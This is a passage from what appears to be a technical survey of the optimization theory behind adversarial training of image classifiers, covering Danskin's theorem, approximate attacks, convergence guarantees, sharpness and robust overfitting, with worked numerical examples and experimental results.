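Smoothness is a less demanding assumption. Suppose the gradient of g changes by at most ℓ times the distance moved in θ and δ together. Adding (ℓ/2)‖θ‖² to g then makes it convex in θ for every δ. A maximum of convex functions is convex, so φ(θ) + (ℓ/2)‖θ‖² is also convex, which means that φ is ℓ-weakly convex. *A Single-Loop Method with Optimal Leading-Order Oracle Complexity* (Zhang, Xu and So, 2026) gives this proof. A weakly convex function can have a kink like that of |u| at zero, but not one like that of −|u|.

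At kinks of the first kind, the length of the gradient is a poor measure of progress. The slope of |θ| is still 1 at θ = 0.01, right next to the minimum. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, therefore use a smoothed version of φ, called its Moreau envelope:

e(θ) = the minimum over u of (φ(u) + ℓ‖u − θ‖²).

If φ is ℓ-weakly convex, the envelope has a gradient everywhere. If the gradient at θ has length r, then θ is within r/(2ℓ) of a point where φ has a subgradient of length at most r. For example, when g = θδ and S = [−1, 1], ℓ is 1 and φ is |θ|. The envelope is θ² for θ between −1/2 and 1/2, so its slope at θ = 0.01 is only 0.02, correctly indicating that the minimum is near.

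Jin and colleagues analyse gradient descent with an attack that comes within τ of the global maximum at every step. They choose steps proportional to 1/√(T + 1) and pick one of the visited points, θ̄, at random. Their theorem has the form

E‖∇e(θ̄)‖² ≤ C/√(T + 1) + 4ℓτ,

where C depends on the starting point, the step size and how steep and curved g can be. A single update shows where the last term comes from. If no gradient of g in θ is longer than G, an update with step size η satisfies

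e(θ₊) ≤ e(θ) − (η/2)‖∇e(θ)‖² + 2ηℓτ + ℓη²G².

With small steps, the envelope is sure to fall as long as ‖∇e(θ)‖² is above 4ℓτ by some margin. Below that level, the attack's error can cancel the progress. With ℓ = 1 and τ = 0.01, training is sure to bring ‖∇e(θ)‖ down to about 0.2, which puts θ within about 0.1 of a nearly stationary point. With ℓ = 100 and the same τ, the corresponding value is about 2, which may be no smaller than ‖∇e(θ)‖ was at the start of training.

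The theorem allows g to have any number of peaks in δ, which makes it the most relevant of these results for deep networks. It does not apply to ReLU networks, because they have no finite ℓ. Smooth activation functions give a finite ℓ, at least while θ stays in a bounded region. But nobody can compute τ, the distance to a global maximum, for a large network. A nearly stationary point may also still have a high worst-case loss.

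### Losses that are strongly concave in the perturbation

A stronger assumption on the attacker's side gives control over the gradient itself. A function of δ is μ-strongly concave if it stays concave after one adds (μ/2)‖δ‖² to it, so it curves downwards at least as much as −(μ/2)‖δ‖² does. If g is μ-strongly concave in δ and S is convex, there is exactly one maximizer, δ*. At δ*, the loss has no upward slope towards any other point of S, since otherwise the attacker could do better. Because of the curvature, moving from δ* to δ̂ must then lower the loss by at least (μ/2)‖δ̂ − δ*‖². The loss at δ̂ is at most τ below the maximum, so

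(μ/2)‖δ̂ − δ*‖² ≤ τ, and therefore ‖δ̂ − δ*‖ ≤ √(2τ/μ).

Now suppose that ∇θ g changes by at most L times the distance moved in δ. By Danskin's theorem, ∇φ(θ) = ∇θ g(θ, δ*), and so

‖∇θ g(θ, δ̂) − ∇φ(θ)‖ ≤ L√(2τ/μ).

For L = 2, μ = 0.5 and τ = 0.01, the error is at most 0.4. Reducing this bound to 0.04 requires a τ a hundred times smaller. If the computed gradient is longer than the error bound, the opposite direction is guaranteed to be a descent direction for φ. In this setting, a trainer can therefore run a rough attack early, when gradients are long, and a more careful one later.

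The extra accuracy takes little computation because gradient ascent converges quickly on strongly concave functions. According to *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems* (Lin, Jin and Jordan, 2019), the number of ascent steps grows only with the logarithm of 1/τ. Strong concavity also speeds up the search for θ. Zhang and colleagues proved matching upper and lower bounds for a broad class of gradient methods. To make the remaining slope of the envelope ten times smaller, the best of these methods need about 100 times as many gradient computations when g is strongly concave in δ, and about 1,000 times as many when it is merely concave.

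Yisen Wang and colleagues used an assumption of this kind in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*. They measure how far an attack is from convergence by the largest increase in the loss that its linear approximation at δ̂ allows:

c(δ̂) = the maximum over δ in S of (δ − δ̂)·∇δ g(θ, δ̂).

If the box has radius 0.1, δ̂ = (0.1, 0.05), and the gradient of g at δ̂ is (3, −1), then the first coordinate is already at its best limit. The second could fall by 0.15, which would raise the linear approximation of g by 0.15, so c(δ̂) = 0.15. If g is concave in δ, it lies below this approximation, so c(δ̂) is an upper bound on τ, the gap between g(δ̂) and the maximum. Computing this bound takes a single gradient. "On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training" proves convergence up to an error proportional to the largest value of c that the trainer tolerates, and proposes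 tolerating a high value early in training and a lower one later.

Without concavity, a small c does not guarantee that the attack's loss is close to the maximum. The value of c is zero at every smooth local maximum, however low the loss is there. It is also zero at δ = 0 in Liang and colleagues' example, where the attack misses the entire worst-case loss.

In 2018 Aman Sinha, Hongseok Namkoong and John Duchi showed how to guarantee strong concavity instead of assuming it. They replaced the fixed limit on each perturbation with a penalty on its size, so the attacker maximizes g(θ, δ) − (γ/2)‖δ‖² over all δ. If the gradient of g in δ changes by at most K times the distance moved, then any γ above K makes this objective (γ − K)-strongly concave. For example, g(θ, δ) = θδ + δ² curves upwards in δ, with K = 2. Its maximum over S = [−1, 1] is |θ| + 1, which has a kink at θ = 0. With γ = 3 the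 attacker instead maximizes θδ − δ²/2, which has the unique maximizer δ = θ, and the penalized worst-case loss θ²/2 is smooth.

Training then minimizes a different quantity, but that quantity still gives an upper bound on φ. For any δ no longer than r, the penalty is at most γr²/2, so the worst-case loss over a Euclidean ball of radius r is at most the penalized worst-case loss plus γr²/2. In the example with r = 1, this bound is θ²/2 + 1.5, which is never below |θ| + 1. The bound becomes useless when γ has to be large. With K = 1,000 and r = 0.1, the added term is more than 5, while a classifier that guesses evenly among ten classes has a cross-entropy of only 2.30. The method therefore suits smooth networks and fairly small perturbations, and Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi used a smooth activation function in place of ReLU.

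The cross-entropy loss of an ordinary ReLU network can't be strongly concave in δ, even locally, because it is convex on each region between ReLU boundaries, and every ball, however small, contains part of such a region. A smooth network's loss might be strongly concave around a single peak. L√(2τ/μ) would then bound the difference between the computed gradient and the gradient at the top of that peak, which is the gradient of φ only if the peak is the highest in S.

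### The term that an inexact attack leaves out

An attack that stops early also breaks the argument for holding δ fixed. Write δ̂(θ) for the perturbation that the attack returns at θ. The loss it reaches is g(θ, δ̂(θ)), and where δ̂ is differentiable, the chain rule gives the slope of this loss as

∂g/∂θ + (∂g/∂δ) · (dδ̂/dθ).

Adversarial training uses only the first term. For an exact maximizer that moves smoothly with θ, the second term is zero. If the attack stops partway up a slope, ∂g/∂δ isn't zero there, and the second term generally isn't zero either.

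Its size is easy to compute for g(θ, δ) = θδ − δ²/2 with S = [−1, 1], whose worst-case loss has slope θ. Let the attack start at δ = 0 and take plain gradient steps of size 0.5, without the sign function. At θ = 0.8 this gives:

| Attack steps | δ̂ | Slope with δ̂ fixed | Slope with both terms | Slope of φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7875 | 0.8 |

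Each extra step halves the error of the usual gradient and divides the error of the full derivative by four.

Yihua Zhang and colleagues (2022) restored a term of this kind in Fast Bi-level Adversarial Training, or FAST-BAT. The name refers to bi-level optimization, in which the solution of one optimization problem enters the objective of another. Their attack takes one gradient step from a starting point z and projects the result onto the box:

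δ̂ = Π(z + (1/λ) · ∇δ g(θ, z)).

The positive constant λ sets the step length. Because the formula contains no sign function, it has a useful derivative in θ. For a coordinate strictly inside its limits, the derivative is 1/λ times the rate at which that coordinate of ∇δ g changes with θ, and it is zero if the projection has clipped the coordinate. FAST-BAT multiplies these derivatives by ∂g/∂δ and adds the result to the usual gradient. With z = 0 and λ = 2, this gives the first row of the table.

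The full derivative is the gradient of the loss that the attack reaches, so it is close to the gradient of φ only if the attack is approaching a global maximum. At any other local maximum, ∂g/∂δ is zero, so the restored term vanishes and the error in the gradient remains. The term is also zero for most attacks in use, because FGSM and PGD contain the sign function, whose derivative is zero almost everywhere.

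### A version of Danskin's theorem for approximate maximizers

Osinenko (2025), in *Towards a constructive framework for control theory*, proposes a version of Danskin's theorem for approximate maximizers, since a computer works with finite precision and generally can't find exact ones. The theorem comes from constructive mathematics, in which a proof that something exists must also give a way to compute it. Osinenko mentions defence against adversarial attacks as an application.

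For a continuously differentiable g and every τ > 0, the theorem makes two claims:

- φ'(θ, h) equals the largest value of h·∇θ g(θ, δ) over all τ-approximate maximizers δ.
- At every τ-approximate maximizer δ, h·∇θ g(θ, δ) differs from φ'(θ, h) by at most τ.

The second claim is false, though it is the one adversarial training would need. In the earlier example g(θ, δ) = θδ with S = [−1, 1], every δ is an exact maximizer at θ = 0, and hence a τ-approximate one for every τ. In the direction h = 1, φ' is 1 but the slope of g at δ = −1 is −1. These differ by 2, so the claim fails for every τ below 2. A more accurate attack wouldn't help, since δ = −1 is already an exact maximizer.

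Half of the first claim is correct. Every exact maximizer is also a τ-approximate one, so by Danskin's original theorem φ'(θ, h) is at most the largest value in the claim. The two are equal for g = θδ at θ = 0, but in general the bound can be far too high. For the earlier losses θ and −θ − 0.01, at θ = 0 with τ = 0.01, the worst-case loss falls at a rate of 1 in the direction h = −1, so φ' = −1. But the second perturbation is within τ of the maximum and its loss rises at a rate of 1, so the largest value is +1.

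The proof's mistake is in the lower bound on φ'. The proof compares the change in φ over a step of length t with the change in g at a fixed perturbation, then divides by t. If that perturbation is within tτ of the worst, its shortfall adds an error of at most τ after the division. The proof then replaces the perturbations within tτ of the worst with the larger set within τ. The error for these can be as large as τ/t, which grows without limit as t shrinks. Katzourakis's formula also starts from τ-approximate maximizers, but avoids this problem by letting τ shrink to zero at the end.

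## Whether the worst-case loss falls in practice

No theorem guarantees that an update based on PGD lowers φ for a deep ReLU network, so Mądry and colleagues relied on experiments. In their training runs on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the loss on PGD examples fell steadily, and they concluded that they were solving the min-max problem. The evidence supports only a weaker conclusion, because PGD's loss is a lower bound on φ.

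### What the training curves measure

The networks also did well in tests after training. Under the strongest attacks that used the networks' own parameters, accuracy was 89.3% on MNIST (ε = 0.3) and 45.8% on CIFAR-10 (ε = 8/255). Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 64.2% when Mądry and colleagues instead made the adversarial examples with seven-step PGD on a separately trained copy of the network. Later networks have done much better. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues used a far larger network and reached about 74% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at the same ε.

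A falling curve of PGD losses does not show that φ is falling. If PGD's loss drops from 2 to 0.5, φ may be 0.5 or 20. Similarly, the FGSM loss of the FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 network would have looked misleadingly good, since the network had 95.1% accuracy under FGSM but 0.0% under PGD.

PGD-trained networks could have the same weakness against some stronger attack. Chen Liu and colleagues tested for this in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* by attacking PGD-trained networks in several ways. One of the attacks, Square, uses no gradients. It changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help. These are the shares of test images that the networks got wrong:

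| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.4 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD as in training | 8.6% | 55.0% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 10.9% | 55.0% |
| APGD, 100 steps | 15.2% | 57.3% |
| Square, 5,000 steps | 19.6% | 50.6% |

On CIFAR-10, the strongest attack beat the training attack by only 2.3 percentage points, and Square did worse than the gradient attacks. On MNIST, Square more than doubled the error. PGD's loss therefore estimates φ better on CIFAR-10, even though the MNIST network looks far more robust.

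The weights of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network suggest a reason. Only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer were active, and each returned zero unless a single pixel was bright enough. With a threshold of 0.5 and ε = 0.3, an attacker can raise a black pixel only to 0.3, so the filter's output stays at zero. This robustness is real, and it lowers φ. But the filter's gradient is also zero below the threshold. If ε is large enough for a black pixel to cross the threshold, PGD may have no gradient to move it there, while a random search can still find a perturbation that does.

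Proving that φ is small requires an upper bound on it, which none of these attacks provides. Some training methods minimize an upper bound, but Liu and colleagues note that these methods greatly reduce accuracy on unperturbed images or work only for particular kinds of network.

### An exact attack on a convex loss

In logistic regression, a formula gives the exact worst-case loss, so there is no uncertainty about the attack, and the loss is convex in the weights. Yet Yi Feng and Andrea Paudice prove in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (November 2026) that for some datasets, gradient descent with a constant step size raises the worst-case loss infinitely often.

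Their dataset has a single example with one large feature and a great many small ones. Here is a reduced version. The label is positive, the first feature is 2, and another 100 features are 0.1 each. The attacker may change every feature by up to 1. The attacker can reverse the sign of the small features, so they are useless for robust classification, but the first feature is always at least 1. The best classifier therefore uses only the first feature. Starting from zero weights, with a step size of 1, training goes like this:

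| Step | First weight | Each small weight | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 3.53 |
| 2 | 1.97 | −0.82 | 88.6 |
| 3 | 2.97 | 0.28 | 21.9 |
| 4 | 3.97 | −0.62 | 64.6 |
| 9 | 8.97 | 0.88 | 69.9 |
| 10 | 9.97 | −0.02 | 0.0006 |

The first weight grows at every step, as it should. The small weights jump back and forth across zero, where the worst-case loss has a kink. Each does little harm alone, but the attacker exploits all 100 of them.

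The loss can still rise after these early fluctuations. Let λ be the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong label on the perturbed example. Every update is proportional to λ, which changes little from one step to the next once it is small. A positive small weight falls by 0.9λ in one step and a negative one rises by 1.1λ, so a weight that starts out positive is 0.2λ higher after one step of each kind. Together, the 100 weights then reduce the worst-case margin by 18λ, while the first weight adds only 2λ. The margin therefore drops by 16λ over the two steps, so at least one of them raises the loss. Feng and Paudice prove that this pattern recurs forever.

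Most of the objections to Danskin's theorem do not apply here. At these points no weight is zero, so the worst perturbation is unique, φ has a gradient, and each update follows its negative exactly. The loss rises because the step is too long. Later rises are tiny because λ goes to zero. Occasionally a small weight takes two downward steps in a row, which cancels the upward drift, and the first weight keeps growing. The loss therefore still approaches zero.

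This happens on every dataset that some linear classifier can separate robustly, meaning that it classifies all the perturbed examples correctly. Feng and Paudice prove that, for any constant step size, the loss after t steps is at most of order 1/t, up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that the direction of the weights converges to the robust maximum-margin direction, which maximizes the smallest margin over all perturbed examples. In the reduced example, this direction gives the small features no weight.

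Their proof expands the squared distance as the proof for the subgradient method does. Larger weights always lower the loss further, so no minimizer exists, and they instead measure the distance from a reference point that moves outwards during training. An earlier result by Yan Li and colleagues (2020) required step sizes that shrink exponentially with the square root of the number of features.

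The direction converges extremely slowly. The error shrinks in proportion to log(log t)/log t, where t is the number of steps, and one of their examples, with two data points and two features, shows that this rate cannot be improved in general. In that example, the two weights grow roughly like 4 log t and 4 log(log t). The ratio of the second weight to the first should ideally be zero, but it is still about 0.19 after a million steps and about 0.12 after a trillion.

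The paper's other main result is that no single number of steps brings the loss close to zero on every robustly separable dataset. For any number of steps T above 64/c, where c is the attack radius and lies between 0 and 2, some robustly separable dataset keeps the loss above a positive constant at step T, whatever the step size. This is consistent with the convergence result because the dataset depends on T, and the loss still goes to zero on any fixed dataset.

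The construction uses 16T⁴ small features of size 1/(4T²) to keep the loss high at every step size. A step size large enough to build up the first weight within T steps makes the weights on the small features swing too far, and one small enough to prevent this leaves the first weight close to zero. For c = 1, the theorem's constant is only log(1 + 1/192), or about 0.005, and a loss that low would be excellent. The proof gives a much higher lower bound for long runs. At T = 10,000, the loss is at least 0.66, hardly better than guessing. But that dataset needs 1.6 × 10¹⁷ features, and even the smallest dataset the theorem allows for c = 1 has about 286 million. The result rules out a general guarantee, but it is weak evidence about ordinary datasets.

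For ordinary logistic regression on separable data, by contrast, Jingfeng Wu and colleagues (2024) proved that the loss may rise at first but eventually falls at every step. They also showed that a well-chosen large step size brings the loss after T steps down to order 1/T², again up to logarithmic factors. Neither guarantee carries over to adversarial training.

### Progress whichever perturbation the attack finds

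A network can also become robust without a guarantee that φ falls at each step. Mianjy and Arora proved this in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* (2023) for networks with one hidden layer of leaky ReLU units, which have a small positive slope for negative inputs instead of a zero slope. They assume that some linear classifier separates the two classes with margin γ, and that the attacker can move each input by a Euclidean distance ν smaller than γ.

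Since ν is less than γ, the linear classifier still classifies every perturbed input correctly, with a margin of at least γ − ν. The slope of a leaky unit is never zero, so every update moves the hidden layer's weights at least slightly in a direction that agrees with this classifier, whether or not the attacker uses the worst allowed perturbation. Mianjy and Arora's proof does not use Danskin's theorem. It combines this movement with a bound on how fast the weights can grow, much as in the classical proof that the perceptron algorithm converges.

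This part of the proof controls the loss only at the perturbations used in training. To cover the others, PGD has to be reasonably good, and Mianjy and Arora make a small change to ensure that it is. If z is the margin, training still minimizes log(1 + e^(−z)), but the attack maximizes −log(1 + e^z). Both expressions rise as z falls, so their worst perturbations are identical. They differ in how strongly they push the attack along. At z = 5, the slope of the first has size 0.007 and that of the second 0.993, so plain gradient ascent barely moves with the first and moves well with the second. (The usual version of PGD takes only the sign of the gradient, so the change would make no difference to it.)

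With this change, if some perturbation makes the network wrong by a large enough margin, a sufficiently long PGD run finds one that gives the wrong label at least about half as much probability as the first does. Therefore, at some point in training, few inputs still have a perturbation that makes the network confidently wrong. The number of training steps grows roughly as 1/(γ − ν)², so with γ = 1, raising ν from 0.5 to 0.9 takes about 25 times as many steps.

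The result holds for any width and any bounded starting weights, which is unusual for a theorem about neural networks. But it assumes data simple enough for a linear classifier to separate. No linear classifier comes close to separating the classes in CIFAR-10, so an update on one image can undo progress on another.

### Gradients that jump

For deep networks, Liu and colleagues studied how fast the gradient of φ can change between two nearby parameter vectors. They assume that the loss g is smooth. Let A bound how fast ∇θ g changes as θ moves, and let B bound how fast it changes as δ moves, with the distance in δ measured by the largest change in any coordinate. Then

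‖∇φ(θ₁) − ∇φ(θ₂)‖ ≤ A‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + 2εB.

The second term accounts for the switch to a new worst perturbation, which may differ from the old one by up to 2ε in each coordinate. This term stays the same however close θ₁ and θ₂ are, so the gradient of φ can jump even though g is smooth.

Liu and colleagues give an example with one parameter θ, one input x = 1 and the loss log(1 + e^(θx)). The worst-case loss is log(1 + e^(θ + ε|θ|)), and its slope jumps by ε at θ = 0, from (1 − ε)/2 to (1 + ε)/2. With ε = 0.6, the slope is 0.2 on the left and 0.8 on the right, so training moves past zero to lower values of θ. With ε = 1.2, the slope is −0.1 on the left and 1.1 on the right, so the minimum is at θ = 0 and the trained model ignores its input. They prove that for any linear classifier, a large enough ε makes zero weights optimal.

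When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some ended up predicting the same class for every image, although the same networks reached good accuracy with ordinary training. Liu and colleagues followed ResNet-18 networks through their first 2,000 updates on CIFAR-10. With larger ε, the gradients were smaller, the parameters moved less, and the error under attack fell more slowly.

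The pattern reversed at the end of training. Over the last 2,000 updates, the gradients were close to zero in ordinary training but clearly larger in adversarial training, and they grew with ε. This is consistent with a theorem in the same paper, which shows that late in a long run of SGD, fewer than 5% of the gradients are longer than 10εB. That bound goes to zero as ε does, but not as the run gets longer. Because it is only an upper bound, it doesn't show that the gradients stay large. The measurements are better evidence of that, and they are what one would expect if training bounces around a kink like the one in |θ|.

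Liu and colleagues also looked for the jumps directly. They moved a trained network's parameters slightly in two opposite directions and ran PGD at both points. The two attacks returned similar perturbations along a random line, but much less similar ones along the line where the loss curved most, and there the error under attack rose sharply. So the worst perturbation seems to change abruptly near the end point of training, at least as far as PGD can find it.

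A simple remedy is to start with ε = 0 and increase it gradually. For ResNet-18, this lowered the error under PGD from 55.0% to 53.5%. Averaging the predictions of three networks saved during one run helped more, lowering the error to 49.0% without the gradual increase.

The jumps should be larger if the perturbations in S can be farther apart. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* examines attacks that may change only a few pixels, but by any amount. At a common setting of 120 pixels with three colour values each, two perturbations can be about 27 apart in Euclidean distance, compared with about 3.5 in the usual box with ε = 8/255. The paper proves a similar inequality for these attacks and extends it to ReLU networks. The bound is rather loose, because part of its constant term remains even when no perturbation is allowed and the loss is smooth. The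 measurements are more convincing, since the loss curved more sharply under sparse attacks than under the usual kinds even when the attacker could change only one pixel.

Sparse attacks also reproduce the failure of FGSM training. A network trained against a one-step sparse attack classified 77.5% of unperturbed images correctly and 90.4% of images perturbed by that attack, but 0.0% under a strong combination of sparse attacks. Weakening the one-step perturbations did not reveal the problem, because the attack perturbed the wrong pixels. The remedy was to smooth the training objective, mainly by replacing the fixed labels with the network's own softer predictions and including the loss on unperturbed images. With some added random noise, one-step training then reached 63.0% under the strong attacks, compared with 65.5% for the best 20-step method, in less than a sixth of the time.

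### Curvature during training

Gradient descent can overshoot even where the loss has no kink, if the loss curves sharply enough. On the parabola sθ²/2, a step of size η multiplies θ by 1 − ηs, so θ converges to the minimum only if the curvature s is below 2/η, which is 200 when η = 0.01. For a network, the corresponding quantity is the sharpness, the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that in ordinary training with full-batch gradient descent, the sharpness tends to rise to about 2/η and then hover there, which they called the edge of stability.

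Feng and Paudice repeated the experiment with adversarial training. They used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images from four classes, squared error in place of cross-entropy, and four kinds of network. The sharpness rose at first, as in ordinary training, but then oscillated and drifted down, to well below 2/η in some runs. The loss on the perturbed images began to oscillate at about the same time, but still fell over longer periods. They saw the same pattern with FGSM and PGD, with Euclidean perturbations, and on a dataset of house numbers. Small random perturbations, redrawn at every step, did not produce it, so a changing training set alone does not explain the decline in sharpness.

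They explain the decline in a model with two parameters, a and b, whose ordinary loss depends only on the product ab and is smallest when ab = 0. In ordinary training, a reaches zero first. Training then stops, and b can stay large, which leaves a curvature of b² in the direction of a. If an attacker can shift a by up to c, the loss depends on (|a| + c)|b|, which is zero only when b = 0. Training therefore has to keep reducing b, and the sharpness ends up of order η + c² instead of close to 2/η.

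Feng and Paudice measured sharpness in the network experiments with the perturbed images held fixed, which is standard practice because the alternative takes too much computation. Their figures therefore describe g at the current perturbations and leave out how φ bends when the worst perturbation changes, so the low sharpness they found is not evidence that φ is smooth. For |θ|, written as the maximum of θδ, the sharpness measured this way is zero everywhere, yet gradient descent with a constant step size keeps jumping across the kink at θ = 0.

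Liu and colleagues found that curvature at the end of training increased with ε, which seems to contradict the decline. But their experiment differed from the one that showed the decline. They trained with small batches and cross-entropy, and they compared finished networks with one another instead of following the sharpness during a run.

### Roughness and test accuracy

Training can also lower φ on the training images without lowering it on new ones. Robey and colleagues saw this robust overfitting with PGD. In *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* (2022), Jiancong Xiao and colleagues linked it to the jumps in the gradient.

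They compare two training runs whose datasets differ in a single image. If the parameters end up close together, no single image had much influence, and the network should do about as well on new images as on the training set. When the loss is smooth and convex, short steps on the same image cannot move the runs farther apart. Only steps that use the differing image can, and these are rarer in a larger dataset, so the runs stay closer. This guarantee can fail when the loss has a kink. On φ(θ) = |θ|, runs at 0.001 and −0.001 that both take a step of 0.1 land at −0.099 and 0.099, which makes them about a hundred times as far apart, even though they used the same data.

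Because of this, their bound on the gap between training and test loss includes a term that more training images do not reduce. They put the term's growth between ε√T and εT, where T is the number of steps. This fits the observation that stopping early helps, but it does not show that kinks cause most of the overfitting in real networks, because the bound describes the worst loss function with jumps of a given size.
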